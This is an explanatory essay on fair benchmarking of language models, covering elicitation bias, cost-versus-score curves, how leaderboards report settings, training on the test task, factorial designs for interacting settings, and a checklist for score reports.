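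A risk assessment needs to test each model at its best. Otherwise, a developer may conclude that a model can't help with an attack when a user with a better prompt could get it to help. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes tests in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without a model. The results depend on how well the novices can use the model as well as on its answers. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, where high elicitation means that developers have optimized the prompts, tools and surrounding software. The difference between the two forecasts shows how much the predicted score depends on that work.

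"At its best" really means the best that somebody found. A company usually knows more about its own model than about a competitor's and has more reason to keep searching. The search also favours lucky results. If an evaluator tries k equally good settings and reports the highest score, the expected excess is at most about

m × SE

where SE is the standard error of one score and m is the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard bell curve. For two settings m is 0.56, and for six it is 1.27. On a test of 198 questions, a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 points, so picking the best of six settings could add about 3.6 points without any real improvement. The true figure is usually smaller, because all six runs use the same questions and their errors tend to go together. Evaluators can avoid most of this bias by choosing the setting on one set of questions and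 reporting the score on another.

When evaluators search for a model's best settings on a knowledge test, they can vary prompts and reasoning modes but not tools. If they allow reasoning, they should also report the score without it.

Testing models at their defaults suits a guide for ordinary users, most of whom never open the settings. But a provider can change a default at any time, and scores measured under the old default then no longer reflect what users get.

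A single score for each model doesn't show which is better value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, discusses an Artificial Analysis ranking in which Fable 5.2 leads at max effort but ties with its rivals at 62 when set to xhigh. OpenAI's graphs for the new Astra and Sol models mostly show top scores similar to Claude's but a much lower price for any given score. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI chose which graphs to feature, but a curve of score against price at least shows how much the last few points of score cost.

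The horizontal axis should show measured cost rather than the effort setting. For GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, max effort was the cheapest level on both harnesses. The standard run cost about $26,000 at max and $48,000 at medium. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but a model that plans well may need fewer moves, and each move costs money. A price cut, however, shifts a cost-based curve even if the model hasn't changed. Counting tokens avoids that, but different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

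### How evaluators report their settings

ARC Prize publishes a configuration file for each model with its reasoning levels and token limits. It often tests several levels and promises to explain why if it leaves one out. Tools such as code execution are off unless the file states otherwise. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, when a model can't produce a full set of outputs, the remaining tasks count as wrong. The scores therefore combine inability to solve tasks with failure to finish, though readers can check which occurred in the published replays.

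A spending limit is also a setting. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, and according to the leaderboard's notes, only systems below this amount are shown. All 12 GPT-6 Astra runs cost more. If ARC Prize had enforced the cap by stopping these runs, the unfinished games would have counted as wrong.

Epoch AI includes the reasoning setting in a model's name, so "Claude Opus 4.6 (max)" is a separate entry from the same model at another setting. Because Epoch's combined scale uses the best result across settings, readers can also see from the label which setting produced that result.

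Artificial Analysis (2026) labels its entries in a similar way. In June 2026, it gave a score of 60 to Claude Fable 5 "with Opus 4.8 fallback" and 56 to Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort. The first label shows that another model answered some of the questions, but not what share. The company also began to publish the average cost, time and output tokens per task for every model.

Artificial Analysis' current index combines nine tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models that accept images receive them in some of those tests, including one built on pages of PDF files, so models don't all get the same input. Removing the images would make the input equal, but the index would stop measuring an ability that many customers pay for.

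OpenAI recommends comparing models on tests that use retained reasoning and compaction, because those settings best match real use in its products. That is good advice for a customer choosing between products, but it is less useful for comparing OpenAI's models with open ones that lack these memory features, because the results would also reflect how well the features work.

### Giving every model the same practice

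Evaluators can equalize the models' preparation as well as the test conditions. Developers increasingly train models on material that resembles popular benchmarks, such as multiple-choice questions or school maths problems. This gives some models more practice than others, which affects their scores, though it isn't cheating, because the material needn't contain the test questions.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared open base models released before and after November 2023. Among models pre-trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K. When the researchers trained every model on the same task-related examples and retested them, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Much of the apparent progress had come from practice with these kinds of task, which the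 researchers call "training on the test task".

The answer format accounted for part of the newer models' advantage. On two other benchmarks, which scored models by the probability they assigned to each possible ending, the newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice with lettered options. The older models had apparently been worse at using the letters, a much narrower weakness than knowing less.

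Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Even benchmarks meant to measure similar skills often ranked the models differently when the models were tested as released. The rankings agreed much more closely after each model had trained on the benchmark's own training data. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from models being unequally prepared for the benchmarks.

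Extra training changes the model's weights, so the score doesn't describe the released model that users will get. The training may also weaken the model's tendency to refuse or its ability to use its reasoning mode. The evaluator has to choose the examples and the length of training, which are new settings that may suit some models better than others. Outsiders can't give a closed model extra training unless its developer offers a training service.

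The method measures a model's potential, so it suits a company that plans to train a model on its own data, or a safety team assessing an open model that criminals could train for their own purposes. The ordinary score is more relevant to a customer who will use the model unchanged, even if part of that score reflects practice.

### Separating the effects of two settings

Evaluators who change several settings at once can't tell which one changed the score. OpenAI published one score with retained reasoning and compaction both off and another with both on, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. To find out, an evaluator needs to test every combination of settings, which statisticians call a factorial design.

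Suppose we test two invented models with reasoning off and on, and grade every reply with both a strict and a lenient parser. That gives eight scores but requires only four runs, because both parsers can read the same replies:

| | Off, strict | Off, lenient | On, strict | On, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 62% | 58% | 80% |
| Model B | 54% | 56% | 70% | 72% |

A setting's main effect is the average change in score from altering it, across all combinations of the other settings. The four scores with reasoning turned on have a mean of 70%, and the four with it turned off have a mean of 58%, so the main effect of reasoning is 12 points. The main effect of lenient parsing is 7 points, and Model A leads Model B by an average of 2 points.

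None of these averages describes Model A well. With the strict parser, reasoning lowers its score by 2 points, while with the lenient parser it adds 18. An interaction is the difference between two such differences:

(80 − 62) − (58 − 60) = 20 points

For Model B the same calculation gives (72 − 56) − (70 − 54) = 0, so reasoning helps it by 16 points whichever parser we use. The two models probably differ because Model A writes longer replies when it reasons and then departs from the required format, so the strict parser misses many of its right answers. Someone should read a sample of the replies to check this, because a lenient parser can also accept wrong answers.

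The interaction between reasoning and parsing changes the ranking. Model A leads by 6 points with reasoning off, trails by 12 with reasoning on and strict parsing, and leads by 8 with reasoning on and lenient parsing. Because of the interaction, we also can't divide Model A's rise from 60% to 80% neatly between the two settings, since their contributions depend on which we change first. If we turn reasoning on first, reasoning contributes −2 points and parsing 22, but if we change the parser first, reasoning contributes 18 and parsing 2.

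ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra show this kind of interaction. Raising the effort from low to max added 45.2 points on the standard harness but only 0.6 with the adapter. The average gain, 22.9 points, describes neither harness. Part of the interaction is due to the ceiling, since a model that already scores 98% can gain at most 2 points. On harder games, reasoning might help more with the adapter too.

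Interactions are harder to measure than differences because they combine the errors of four scores instead of two. With 400 separate questions for each score and accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 2.3 points for one score, 3.2 for a difference between two scores and 4.6 for an interaction. An interaction of 5 points could therefore easily arise by chance, but one of 20 points is unlikely to. Using the same questions throughout usually reduces the error, and grading the same replies with both parsers reduces it further.

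An evaluator who can't test every combination should at least vary the settings most likely to affect the models differently. A trial with a few dozen questions per combination is enough to detect a large interaction like Model A's.

### What a score report should state

A reader can judge a comparison between models if the report states:

- what the score is meant to measure, and how the evaluators chose the settings for each model
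- the exact model version, the company that ran it, the date, the state of its safeguards and the share of tasks that any fallback model answered
- the reasoning setting that the evaluators requested and the number of reasoning tokens that the model used
- the full prompt, any solved examples, the tools, and what the harness let the model remember between steps
- the limits on output, time and spending, and how many replies reached them
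- separate counts of right, wrong, refused, blocked, unreadable and missing answers, with the rule that turned them into a score
- the method of answer extraction and how often it disagreed with human readers
- the number of questions and runs, the margin of error, and how many settings the evaluators tried before choosing the published one
- the tokens and cost per task, with the prices on the day of the test
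- any extra training that the evaluators gave the model before testing it
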